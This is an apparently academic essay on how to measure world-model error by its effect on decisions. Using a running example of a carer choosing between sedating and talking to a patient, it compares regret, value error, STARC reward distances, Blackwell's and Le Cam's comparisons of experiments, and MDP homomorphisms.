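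Prediction errors do accumulate over longer plans in practice. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a world model for simulated robots, which predicts many steps ahead by repeatedly taking its own predictions as inputs. In a task where a finger spins an object, the squared error of the predicted state grew from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after twenty. When the researchers made the planner look 20 steps ahead instead of 6, performance fell on three of four tasks, by 9% to 86%. The planner replans from the real state after every step, so it can do well with a model that is accurate only a few steps ahead.

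### Large errors without regret

Small value errors guarantee small regret, but the converse is false. Suppose a hospital's model wrongly predicts a grant worth 10 whatever the carers do. It values sedating at 10.9 and talking at 10.7, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.7. Both values are 10 too high, but sedating still ranks first, so the plan is the same and the regret is zero. Multiplying every value by the same positive number wouldn't change the plan either.

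Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, use this fact to tighten the bound. They multiply a model's predicted costs for a list of candidate plans by a positive number and add a constant, choosing both to bring the predictions as close as possible to the true costs. The largest error that remains is the "decision-relevant residual". Rescaling doesn't change which candidate has the lowest predicted cost, so the earlier proof applies to the rescaled costs, and regret is at most twice the residual. The residual is zero for the hospital with the imaginary grant.

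Much of a real model's prediction error is shared in this way. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four families of world model on four tasks in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, with 256 starting points per task and 300 candidate action sequences from each. They split the error in the predicted end states into a part common to all candidates and a part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the part that differs ranked the candidates better than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error.

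However, an error shared by all predicted states can still be harmful. These planners score each candidate by its distance from a goal, so shifting every prediction in one direction has roughly the same effect as moving the goal in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues show that such a shift can reorder the candidates if it is about as large as their distance from the goal.

### Why regret is not a distance

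Regret lacks three properties that define a distance: it can change when the two models swap roles, it can be zero between different models, and it can violate the triangle inequality, meaning that the regret between two models can exceed the sum of the regrets through an intermediate model.

Under the refined utility, regret depends on which model is used for planning. Planning with the rival model gives a regret of 0.34 in the true model. Planning with the true model gives a regret of 0.2 in the rival model, because the resulting plan is to talk, which is worth 0.7 there, while sedating would be worth 0.9. Under the coarse utility, both regrets are zero even though the models differ.

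To see how the triangle inequality fails, suppose someone is choosing between two actions, a and b. They plan with a quick model, check the plan in a simulator, and then act in the real world.

| | Value of a | Value of b | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model | 1 | 0 | a |
| Simulator | 1 | 1.01 | b |
| Real world | 0 | 1 | b |

The quick model's plan is action a, which loses 0.01 in the simulator. The simulator's plan is action b, which loses nothing in the real world. The quick model's plan loses 1 in the real world, a hundred times the sum of the two smaller regrets. The two actions are nearly tied in the simulator, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing there, however large the loss is in the real world.

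Low regret from planning with a model and acting in a simulator, together with low regret from planning with the simulator and acting in the world, does not limit the regret from planning with the model and acting in the world. This is a problem for anyone who validates a model in stages. Taking the larger of the regrets in the two directions makes the measure symmetric but does not solve the problem. For example, if actions a and b have values (0.01, 0) in the first model, (0, 0.01) in the second and (0, 1) in the third, this larger regret is 0.01 between the first and second models and 0 between the second and third, but 1 between the first and third.

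The largest value error is symmetric and does obey the triangle inequality. It also reveals the mismatch in this case, because the quick model and the simulator differ by 1.01 in their values for b.

### Ties and starting states

If several policies are optimal in M, the definition needs a rule for choosing one. For example, one of the faulty training losses described earlier produces a model in which both treatments always work. Under the coarse utility, that model's regret is 0 if the carer happens to sedate and 0.2 if the carer talks.

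Breaking ties in the model's favour would give zero regret to any model that values every policy equally, even though such a model is no help in choosing. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) breaks ties towards the worse option when calculating how much a choice can lose. This avoids rewarding uninformative models, though it overstates the expected loss for someone who would break ties by tossing a coin. Under any tie-breaking rule, when a model values two policies almost equally, a tiny change in the model can switch its plan and make its regret jump.

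Regret also depends on how we treat the starting states. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines regret for one combination of start and goal, then averages over all combinations. If a plan has a regret of 1 from one of a hundred equally likely starting states and 0 from the rest, its average regret is 0.01 and its worst-case regret is 1. The average is the natural choice when we know how often each start will occur. The worst case is safer when those frequencies might change, but it can be set by a start that hardly ever occurs.

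A model can rank policies correctly on every task and still favor the wrong one when a single policy has to serve all the tasks. Suppose policy A succeeds with 60% of patients on one ward and 20% on another, while policy B succeeds with 50% and 90%. Averaged over the two wards, B is better, by 70% to 40%. A model predicts 100% for A and 0% for B on the first ward, and 40% for A and 50% for B on the second. It ranks the policies correctly on each ward but puts A ahead on average, by 70% to 25%. If the hospital adopts A on both wards, its average success rate will be 30 percentage points lower than with B. Viola proves that even a perfect score cannot guarantee a good choice of a single policy if it is based only on comparisons within tasks.

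### Distances between reward functions

A similar problem arises when the world model is fixed and the reward functions differ. If someone finds the best policy for reward R₂, how much can they lose, as measured by R₁? *STARC* (2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", introduced a family of distances between reward functions to answer this. The method removes any part of a reward function that cannot affect its ranking of policies, scales what remains to a standard size, and measures the distance between the results. For a single decision, the first two steps are subtracting a constant from the rewards and dividing by their spread.

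A useful distance should limit how much anyone can lose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this requirement, known as soundness, for pairs of policies. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever π₂ is at least as good as π₁ by R₂,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the expected value by R₁. In other words, if R₂ favours a switch from π₁ to π₂, the loss by R₁ is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of everything at stake under R₁. Completeness is the matching lower bound: if the distance is large, some switch of this kind must lose a lot.

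Every STARC distance is sound and complete, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that any other distance with both properties is within constant multiples of a STARC distance. Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, are neither sound nor complete in this sense.

The quick model, simulator and real world show how this restores the triangle inequality. Because there is only one decision, we can treat the values in each row of the table as a reward function. The quick model's plan loses only 0.01 in the simulator, but that is the entire difference between the simulator's best and worst actions. The STARC distance between the quick model and the simulator is therefore the maximum possible. The simulator and the real world rank the actions the same way, so the distance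 between them is zero.

The drawback is that STARC ignores how large the differences in value are. A small advantage for b in the simulator counts the same as a large one in the real world, so we have to multiply by the range of values to recover the loss in its original units. STARC also takes the transition probabilities as fixed. It works for the table because, with a single decision, we can put each model's predictions into the reward, but over several steps, models with different transition probabilities no longer fit this framework.

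### Measuring regret on a list of plans

Researchers usually can't calculate the best policy for a robot, so many of them list candidate action sequences, use a model to choose one, and run every candidate in a simulator to see which was best. If they use two models to choose from the same list, any difference in regret comes from the models' scores rather than the search for candidates.

This method measures only how well a model chooses from the list. If every candidate fails equally badly, the regret is zero. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) therefore also reports how often the list of 64 candidates contained a successful one. Papers also scale regret differently, so their values are not comparable. That study divides regret by the regret of a random choice, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition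 Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, compare the 30 candidates a model ranks highest with the 30 that are truly best, and divide the difference by the range of outcomes on the list.

*HaM-World* reports a test of this kind on 600 situations from four simulated control tasks. Two world models, HaM-World and an established alternative called TD-MPC2, each scored the same 64 candidates from the same starting state.

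| | HaM-World | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.326 | 0.672 |
| Average error in predicted reward | 0.185 | 0.607 |
| Best candidate ranked first | 33% | 15% |
| Rank correlation with true order | 0.42 | 0.26 |

HaM-World did better on every line, but its reward error was 70% lower while its regret was only 51% lower. The correlation between regret and reward error was 0.474, which the researchers take as evidence that the two move together. They do, but at that correlation, a straight-line relationship with reward error accounts for only about 22% of the variation in regret. The bound of 2ε allows such a loose relationship because ε is the largest error on the list, while this test reports the average. Errors shared by all candidates also raise the average without affecting the choice.

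High correlations between a simulator's scores and real outcomes can be misleading too. Viola calculates how much regret is possible when someone uses such a simulator to choose among K policies for each task. A correlation of r rules out the worst possible choice on every task only if 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K, so with fifteen policies even a correlation of 0.9 is not enough. A mistake that loses g adds only about g² to the squared error, so a simulator can cause a modest mistake on every task and still have a high correlation. Viola also examines 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation. None guarantees a choice within five percentage points of the best, and even the highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst cases, and a simulator with ordinary random errors would usually do much better.

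In their grid world, Wang and colleagues compared 77 pairs of models whose total errors were within 10% of each other. Across these pairs, the difference in error on the decision-relevant features had a correlation of 0.97 with the difference in success. So for these models, error on those features explained nearly all the differences in success that total error did not.

The result is weaker for models trained on data. The researchers made most of their models by adding random noise to the true dynamics, but they trained seven, and neither kind of error ranked those seven reliably. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. It ignored the distracting features, and its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. Another model was trained on random play, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average error on each feature was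 small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, so the planner never found a way through the door and its success rate was 0%.

### The world model's share and the planner's share

A planner can choose badly even with perfect predictions if its cost function is a poor guide to success. Lu and colleagues separate this from the effect of the world model. Let j be the candidate the planner chooses using the model's predictions, k the one it would choose using the true outcomes, and m the one that really is best. Writing q for how far each candidate ends up from success,

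q_j − q_m = (q_j − q_k) + (q_k − q_m).

The difference between j and k comes from the world model, and the difference between k and m comes from the cost function. The first difference can be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes leads by luck to a better plan than the cost function would have picked with a correct one.

The researchers tested two families of models that predict image features, on five simulated tasks with 128 candidates from each starting state. Before any further training, wrong predictions caused bad choices in 28% to 94% of starting states, depending on the model and task. The cost function caused bad choices in 0% to 20%.

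Further training then reduced the prediction error in all 18 configurations but improved choices by very different amounts. In two configurations, the squared error fell by the same 23%. This closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those based on true outcomes when the task was to push a block into position, but only 8% when the task was to move a cube, which was too little to distinguish from no change. The decision-relevant residual fell by 19% for the block and 3% for the cube. Across all 18 configurations, the reduction in this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error.

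By contrast, Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that the planner's objective limited performance more than the world model did. An agent had to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door, and its planner scored each plan by the squared distance between the features of the predicted final image and those of the goal image. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away, although the world model was still fairly accurate 75 steps ahead. The distance between image features stopped growing once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and shrank beyond about 120 units, so the planner could improve its score by moving the agent further away.

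Singh left the world model unchanged and replaced the cost function with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images. The agent then reached 49 of 50 distant goals, up from 13. The new cost function estimated straight-line distance less accurately than another replacement Singh tried, but it led to better plans because it accounted for the wall between the rooms.

The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues looked only 25 steps ahead, where Singh's original cost function also worked well. Singh's evidence comes from one environment, and the learned cost function did much worse with another set of model weights: it reached 34% of distant goals, while a simpler replacement reached 70%. Still, when most of the regret comes from the cost function, improving the world model can't remove that part.

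### A wall missing from the model

The simulation lemma requires accurate predictions for every state and action, but developers can test only a sample. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, shows how much this difference can matter for code world models, which are programs, usually written by a language model, that simulate an environment. In one experiment, a cart moves along a track with a small reward to the left and a larger one to the right, behind a wall. A hand-written model leaves out the wall but matches the true dynamics to within 10⁻⁹ on any test in which the cart doesn't touch the wall.

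With the wall at position 4, a planner earned an average of 0.00002 per episode using this model and 17.77 using the true model, while random actions earned 0.53. In every episode with this model, the planner drove the cart towards the larger reward, hit the wall, and kept choosing the same action until time ran out. Yu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which planners favour states where the model is too optimistic. Good average accuracy does little to prevent this, because the planner visits those states disproportionately often.

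The chance that testing catches the mistake depends on how often test runs reach the wall. If a random run touches it with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. With the wall at position 4, 13.5% of random runs touch it, so 40 runs would all miss it only 0.3% of the time. With the wall at position 8, only 1.1% of runs touch it, and 40 runs would all miss it 63% of the time. The planner does almost as badly at position 8 as at position 4, with an average return of 0.02.

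More varied tests help if the model's author can learn from them. In this experiment and a similar one with a pendulum, versions of GPT-5 wrote the missing rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts when their data included a collision. They never did so when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region.

In all of these experiments, the researchers choose the utility in advance, as a reward or a goal, and use it to judge every plan. Even Singh's new cost function changed only how the planner pursued its goals, not which outcomes counted as success. An omitted feature can therefore increase the measured regret only if it affects the chosen utility.

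## Testing on every decision instead of one

A measure that covers every utility still counts a feature that one chosen utility ignores. Under the refined utility, the carer who trusts the rival model, in which the sedative leaves patients calm and alert, has a regret of 0.34. If the utility can be anything between 0 and 1, the regret is largest for someone who cares almost only about avoiding sedation. For example, with a utility of 1 for calm and alert, 0.99 for agitated and 0 for calm but sedated, the rival model values sedating at 0.999 and talking at 0.997, so the carer sedates. In the true model, talking is worth 0.997 and sedating 0.099, so the regret is 0.898. As the utility of "agitated" approaches 1, the regret approaches 0.9, which is the total variation between the two models' predictions for the sedative.

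In the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians developed a general theory for comparing sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions.

### Blackwell's theorem

An information source, or "experiment", gives a signal whose probabilities depend on the true state. In the patient example, a full examination reveals the fine state, while a chart records only "calm" or "agitated". A decision problem consists of prior probabilities for the states, a set of actions, and a utility for each action in each state. The decision maker sees the signal and then acts.

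A source q is a garbling of a source p if someone could produce q's signals by altering p's signals, perhaps at random, without looking at the state again. By Blackwell's theorem, this is possible exactly when p is at least as good as q in every decision problem. The result goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and to work by Sherman and Stein on experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

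One direction is easy to prove. If q is a garbling of p, someone who sees p can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have on q, so they can always do at least as well as someone who sees only q.

The other direction has a geometric proof, which uses a decision problem whose actions are q's possible signals. Each rule for acting on p's signals produces a table of each action's probability in each state, and these tables form a convex set. If q is not a garbling of p, then q's own table lies outside the set, and a flat surface separates it from the set. Expected utility is a weighted sum of a table's entries, so the coefficients of that surface define a utility for which q does better than p.

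The chart is a garbling of the examination, because anyone can replace "calm and alert" and "calm but sedated" with "calm". The examination is not a garbling of the chart, because any method of guessing alertness from the entry "calm" will report "alert" equally often for calm patients who are alert and those who are sedated. By the theorem, the chart can't be better for any decision, and the examination must be strictly better for some. An example is deciding whether to ask a calm patient to consent to further treatment, which is worthwhile only if the patient can answer.

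### Le Cam's deficiency

Lucien Le Cam turned this yes-or-no comparison into a number, which measures how well someone who sees p can imitate q:

δ(p, q) = min over garblings K of the max over states s of TV( K p(·|s), q(·|s) ).

TV is total variation, and K p(·|s) is the distribution of signals after garbling p in state s. The deficiency is the error of the best garbling in the state where that garbling does worst, so it is 0 when q is a garbling of p. A survey, *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016), traces the link between deficiency and decisions to a theorem that Le Cam published in 1964. In the version in Wang's *Complementary Information Sources* (2026), the deficiency equals the largest amount by which q's expected utility can exceed p's in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1.

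To imitate the examination, someone who has only the chart must guess whether each "calm" patient is alert or sedated. If they guess "alert" with probability x, they are wrong with probability 1 − x about alert patients and x about sedated ones. The larger of these error probabilities is smallest at x = ½, so the deficiency is 0.5. The matching decision problem is to name the condition of a calm patient who is equally likely to be alert or sedated, with a utility of 1 for a correct answer. The expected utility is 1 with the examination and 0.5 with the chart. For a cell with n members, the same calculation gives a deficiency of 1 − 1/n.

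The deficiency in the other direction is 0. The Le Cam distance is the larger of the two deficiencies. Unlike the larger of two regrets, it obeys the triangle inequality, because the total error of two successive imitations is at most the sum of their individual errors.

The deficiency would also be 0.5 for a model that merged calm patients with white bedsheets and calm patients with blue ones, even in a ward where every sheet is white, because the worst case covers all priors. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) uses a version that fixes the prior and averages the imitation error over the states. Suppose carers toss a coin to choose between talking and sedating, so that afterwards 35% of patients are calm and alert, 45% are calm but sedated, and 20% are agitated. If a model merges the two calm groups, the best imitation labels every calm patient "sedated" and is wrong about the alert 35%,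 so the average deficiency is 0.35. If a model merges sheet colours instead, the average deficiency is 0 when every sheet is white, but 0.4 when half the calm patients have blue sheets. Fixing the prior removes distinctions that never arise, but in the ward with mixed sheets, the deficiency is still higher for losing sheet colour than for losing alertness.

### Predictive scores as collections of decisions

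A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one example. Another is the logarithmic score, whose average penalty for a wrong forecast is the KL divergence. Mark Schervish showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of losses from two-action decisions.

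Each simple decision has a threshold c between 0 and 1. Acting costs c if the event doesn't happen, and failing to act costs 1 − c if it does, so acting is better when the event's probability is above c. Someone with forecast q acts if q is above c. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score, counted as a loss, is

S(q, y) = ∫₀¹ loss_c(q, y) w(c) dc,

where w(c) is the weight on the decision with threshold c. A constant weight of 2 gives squared error, and w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score.

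A wrong forecast changes the action only when the threshold c lies between the forecast q and the true probability p. The average penalty is therefore the integral of |p − c| w(c) over the thresholds between p and q.

The patient's decision under the coarse utility is one of these simple decisions. Its threshold c is the sedative's chance of working, 0.9. Talking's true chance of working, 0.7, is below that threshold. Of the two forecasts compared earlier, 0.45 is also below it and causes no regret, while 0.95 is above it and causes a regret of |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. The squared error is 0.0625 for both. The logarithmic score gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 0.5 and about 11 to a threshold of 0.9, which is why KL divergence was higher for the optimistic forecast of 0.95.

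A predictive score is therefore also a decision-weighted measure, but its weights come from a formula instead of from anyone's priorities. The connection extends beyond yes-or-no events. As van Rooyen explains, any decision problem yields a proper score if we rate each forecast by the loss from the action that is best under that forecast. In a blog post, Pruss (2025) works out when one experiment is at least as good as another by every proper score, and traces the mathematics back to Blackwell's 1953 paper.

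### The H-divergence

Between one decision and all of them lies a chosen family. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues introduced the H-divergence for this purpose in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* (2022). It starts from a set of actions and a loss for each combination of action and outcome. Let H(p) be the smallest expected loss that any single action can achieve when outcomes follow p. In its simplest form, the divergence between p and q is

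D(p, q) = H( (p + q)/2 ) − ½ ( H(p) + H(q) ).

This is the extra loss from choosing one action for an even mixture of p and q instead of the best action for each. It is zero exactly when some action is optimal for both. It can also be read as the smallest average regret that a single action can have under p and q, so it is symmetric, unlike the regret of one model in another.

Suppose a carer must decide before giving the sedative whether to book an interview for afterwards. The loss is 1 if they book and the patient isn't alert, or if they don't book and the patient is alert. In the true model, the best choice is not to book, with a loss of 0. In the rival, the best choice is to book, with a loss of 0.1. In the mixture, 45% of patients are alert, so the best choice is not to book, with a loss of 0.45. The divergence is this loss minus the average of the other two, which is 0.45 − 0.05 =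 0.4. If the decision were whether to keep a nurse nearby in case the patient is agitated, the divergence would be 0, because the chance of agitation is 0.1 in both models.

If the actions are probability forecasts and the loss is the logarithmic score, H is Shannon entropy and the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much predictions differ. The same formula can therefore give no weight to alertness or compare whole distributions, depending on the family of decisions.

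### What an agent's choices reveal

A broad set of tasks can also force an agent to learn how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind for an agent observed only through its choices.

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process with goals instead of rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to be in a certain set of states, or to take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n, and the agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences.

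A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes a regret bound: for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. Under these conditions, anyone who can query a deterministic agent can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

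|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on how often a transition will happen, and the agent's first action shows which bet it has taken. Suppose calm patients eventually become agitated again, so carers can sedate the same patient many times. If the agent sedates first, it succeeds only if at most k of the next ten sedations leave the patient calm but sedated. If it talks first, it succeeds only if more than k of them do.

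The experimenter raises k from 0 and notes when the agent switches. With a true probability of 0.9, the chance of more than eight successes in ten is 0.74, but the chance of more than nine is 0.35. A perfect agent therefore talks first at k = 8 and sedates first at k = 9, which gives the estimate 9/10. Ten trials need a goal of depth 21, for which the formula bounds the error at 0.095.

A less capable agent reveals as much as a better one if it can handle longer goals, because the guarantee depends on n and δ only through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ). An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one gives the same guarantee at depth 201 as a perfect agent at depth 21. The guarantee is less useful for rare transitions. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is 0.003, three times the probability, so even a good agent may know little about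 it.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices for goals about only the next state don't bound any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. If every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given probability. At most, one-step choices show which action is better for each goal.

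Replacing goals with graded utilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model is right about the sedative but predicts that talking leaves 35% of patients calm and alert, 45% calm but sedated, and 20% agitated. For each outcome, the predicted difference in probability between talking and sedating is half the true difference. The model therefore ranks the two treatments correctly under every utility, and its regret is always zero, even though its prediction for talking is 0.45 from the truth in total variation. The carer needs a third option with known odds to expose the error. In the multi-step goals, the count k serves this purpose, much as the threshold c does in Schervish's decisions.

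To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and asked them to choose between goals of various depths. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at a depth setting of 10 to 0.032 at 100, then barely changed up to 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's regret bound, but the method still worked well on average. These agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not how well it would work on an agent that had learned without an explicit model.

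### Random choices, hidden states and Q-values

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. For a fixed δ below ½, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

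Simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as a run of r successes or a run of s failures. For the sedative, one failure has probability 0.1. A run of 21 successes is slightly more likely, at 0.109, and a run of 22 is slightly less likely, at 0.098. An agent that chooses the run of 21 over one failure, but one failure over the run of 22, reveals that the sedative's success rate lies between about 0.897 and 0.901. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

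The theorem still holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, as long as the goals refer to the true states. The agent has no deadline, so it can move at random until it reaches the right state, and it may never know that it has done so. Its only real decision is the first one, when it chooses the more likely bet. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if goals refer to observations instead. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

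Values reveal more than choices, because they include amounts as well as rankings. Letcher and colleagues start from an agent's Q-values, which give the expected total reward for taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. For each goal g and possible next state s′, let M(g, s′) be the reward for reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Then, for every state s and action a,

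M P(s, a) = Q(s, a),

where P(s, a) is the list of probabilities for the next state and Q(s, a) is the list of Q-values, one for each goal. If the agent's policy and rewards are known, P(s, a) is the only unknown. The equation has a unique solution if the columns of M, one for each state, are linearly independent. This requires at least as many goals as states. If each action always leads to a single state, it is enough for the columns to differ, and one typical goal will do. Equally distant squares in a maze are an exception, because their columns match.

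In practice, fewer goals can be enough. In versions of the four-room building, Letcher and colleagues recovered almost perfect models from one goal when the outcomes of moves were certain, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four target positions, then recovered a model from that agent. Policies trained entirely inside the model reached chosen angular velocities almost optimally, although the original agent's rewards had depended only on position.

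### Narrow and complete sets of decisions

A narrow test set can leave out something a person values. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) shows a similar effect in training. Four hidden quantities determined part of an image, which also contained a more conspicuous distraction. A simple readout of the model's internal state explained 10% of the variation in the four quantities when the model had to predict a single value, and 77% when it had to predict all four. As the number of independent targets rose from one to four, so did the number of quantities the model retained. This applied only to quantities the model had not already learned in other ways, such as by reconstructing the image.

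Testing on every decision leaves nothing out, but it also removes the reason for weighting errors by their effect on decisions. Value equivalence over all policies and functions allows only the true model, Le Cam's deficiency becomes an error in imitating signals, and the agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem must encode every common transition. All of these measure predictive accuracy, and an error about a change of bedsheets counts as much as an error about a change in alertness.

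Using many goals doesn't avoid the dilemma if they all refer to coarse states. This is an inference from Richens and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't address the case directly. Suppose alert and sedated patients relapse at the same rate, and every goal mentions only treatments and whether the patient is calm or agitated. The coarse model is then itself a Markov process, so the theorem applies to it. An agent that can achieve long enough goals reveals that talking calms 70% of agitated patients and sedation calms 90%.

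It can't reveal how those calm patients divide into alert and sedated. Suppose an agent looks only at whether the patient is calm and is optimal for every coarse goal in the true model. Each policy that uses only this information has the same chance of achieving each goal in the rival model as in the true one. Seeing whether the patient is alert wouldn't help, because alertness doesn't affect the next coarse state. The agent is therefore optimal in both models, so its choices can't show which one is true. This matches Cifuentes's point about goals that refer to observations.

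Q-values have the same limit. If the reward and the policy depend only on the coarse state, continuing from "calm and alert" has the same value as continuing from "calm but sedated". The two columns of M are then identical, no matter how many coarse goals we add.

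## What these measures detect when the utility belongs to the coarser model

The carer's written utility uses only the terms "calm" and "agitated", so it doesn't distinguish alert patients from sedated ones. Adding more goals in the same two terms doesn't help, and value error and regret measured with those goals don't distinguish these patients either.

1. A measure that weights errors by their effect on decisions needs a utility on the states it compares.
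2. The only stated utility is on coarse states.
3. To compare the models, we carry that utility over to the fine states through the abstraction map.
4. The resulting utility is constant within every cell.

It follows that if the coarse model's transition probabilities are right, value error and regret are zero, whichever states the coarse model merges.

### Why both scores are zero

The proof relies on the idea of an MDP homomorphism, a map from a detailed Markov decision process (MDP) to a smaller one that preserves both rewards and transitions. Ravindran and Barto introduced it in 2001, and Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, set out the theory. If both models have the same actions, the map φ has to meet two conditions for every fine state s and action a:

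- The expected reward is the same in both models: r(s,a) = r̄(φ(s),a).
- The transition probabilities add up: for every coarse state c, the sum of p(s′|s,a) over the fine states s′ in c equals p̄(c|φ(s),a).

The condition on transitions is the one in the definition of refinement, and is called lumpability in the theory of Markov chains. The probability of moving from one cell to another must be the same from every state in the first cell.

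A pulled-back utility then meets the condition on rewards automatically. The expected reward of an action is a sum of probabilities times utilities, and every fine state in a cell has the same utility, so we can add up the probabilities cell by cell:

Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) u(φ(s′)) = Σ_c p̄(c|φ(s),a) u(c).

Any policy for the coarse model can be followed in the fine one by taking the same action in every state of a cell. If the Bellman updates start from 0 in both models, the values agree at the start. Suppose that after k updates each fine state has the same value as its coarse state. The next update adds the expected reward, which is equal in the two models, to the discounted expected value of the next state. The values after k updates are constant within cells, so the same regrouping applies and the two models still agree after k + 1 updates. By induction, they agree after every update and in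 the limit, so the value error is zero for every coarse policy.

The coarse plan has zero regret, but proving this takes one more step. The fine model also allows policies that treat alert and sedated patients differently, so we have to rule out that one of those does better than any coarse policy. If we replace the policy's average over actions with the maximum, the same induction shows that the best achievable value from a fine state equals the best achievable value from its coarse state, which the coarse plan already reaches.

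Panangaden and colleagues prove the same results for continuous states and actions. The sums become integrals, and it takes some work to show that a matching fine policy exists.

The agreement between the two models also doesn't depend on adding up rewards, because under any coarse policy they give every sequence of coarse states the same probability. A carer who dislikes risk, or who cares only about the longest calm spell, would rate each coarse policy the same under both models, as long as the utility depends only on coarse states and actions.

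Exact homomorphisms are rare in practice, so Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) look for a less demanding condition in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*. They treat each coarse state as a weighted mixture of fine states, and its reward as the weighted average of their rewards. If one set of weights works for every policy, the value of a coarse state is the average of the fine states' values under the same weights, and the best policies of the two models correspond.

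They describe this condition as strictly weaker than a homomorphism, but the patient is a counterexample. The patient meets both homomorphism conditions under the coarse utility, yet no single set of weights for "calm" fits both policies, because every calm patient is alert after talking and sedated after the sedative. In any case, the method averages rewards over fine states, so it needs those rewards first.

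### The patient's regret under different utilities

The coarse model's plan, to sedate, has a regret of 0 by the pulled-back utility and 0.34 by the refined one. More generally, let calm but sedated be worth x, and keep calm and alert at 1 and agitated at 0. The regret of sedating is then

max(0, 0.7 − 0.9x).

| Utility of calm but sedated (x) | True value of sedating | Value error of the coarse model | Regret |
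|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 7/9 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Regret vanishes at the threshold found earlier, 7/9, although the coarse model still overvalues the sedative until x reaches 1.

The two models are the same in every row, and only the utility changes. The bottom row uses the pulled-back utility, and both of its scores are zero. These zeros correctly show that the carer loses no coarse utility, but they are no evidence that x is close to 1. They also can't test whether the merger matters, because using the pulled-back utility already assumes that it doesn't.

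### Objections to the premises

Total variation and Le Cam's deficiency detect the merger of the two calm states without a stated utility, but they can give just as much weight to a merger of bedsheet colours. A measure can exclude unimportant distinctions only if someone has judged which ones matter.

A more practical objection is that the carer knows more than the written utility contains. If told what the sedative does, the carer might immediately assign calm but sedated a utility of 0.4. Asking is clearly right when someone already suspects that a distinction matters. Without such a suspicion, there are 511 ways to split a cell of ten fine states into two groups, and value error and regret can't help us choose which split to ask about, because both are zero for every split under the pulled-back utility.

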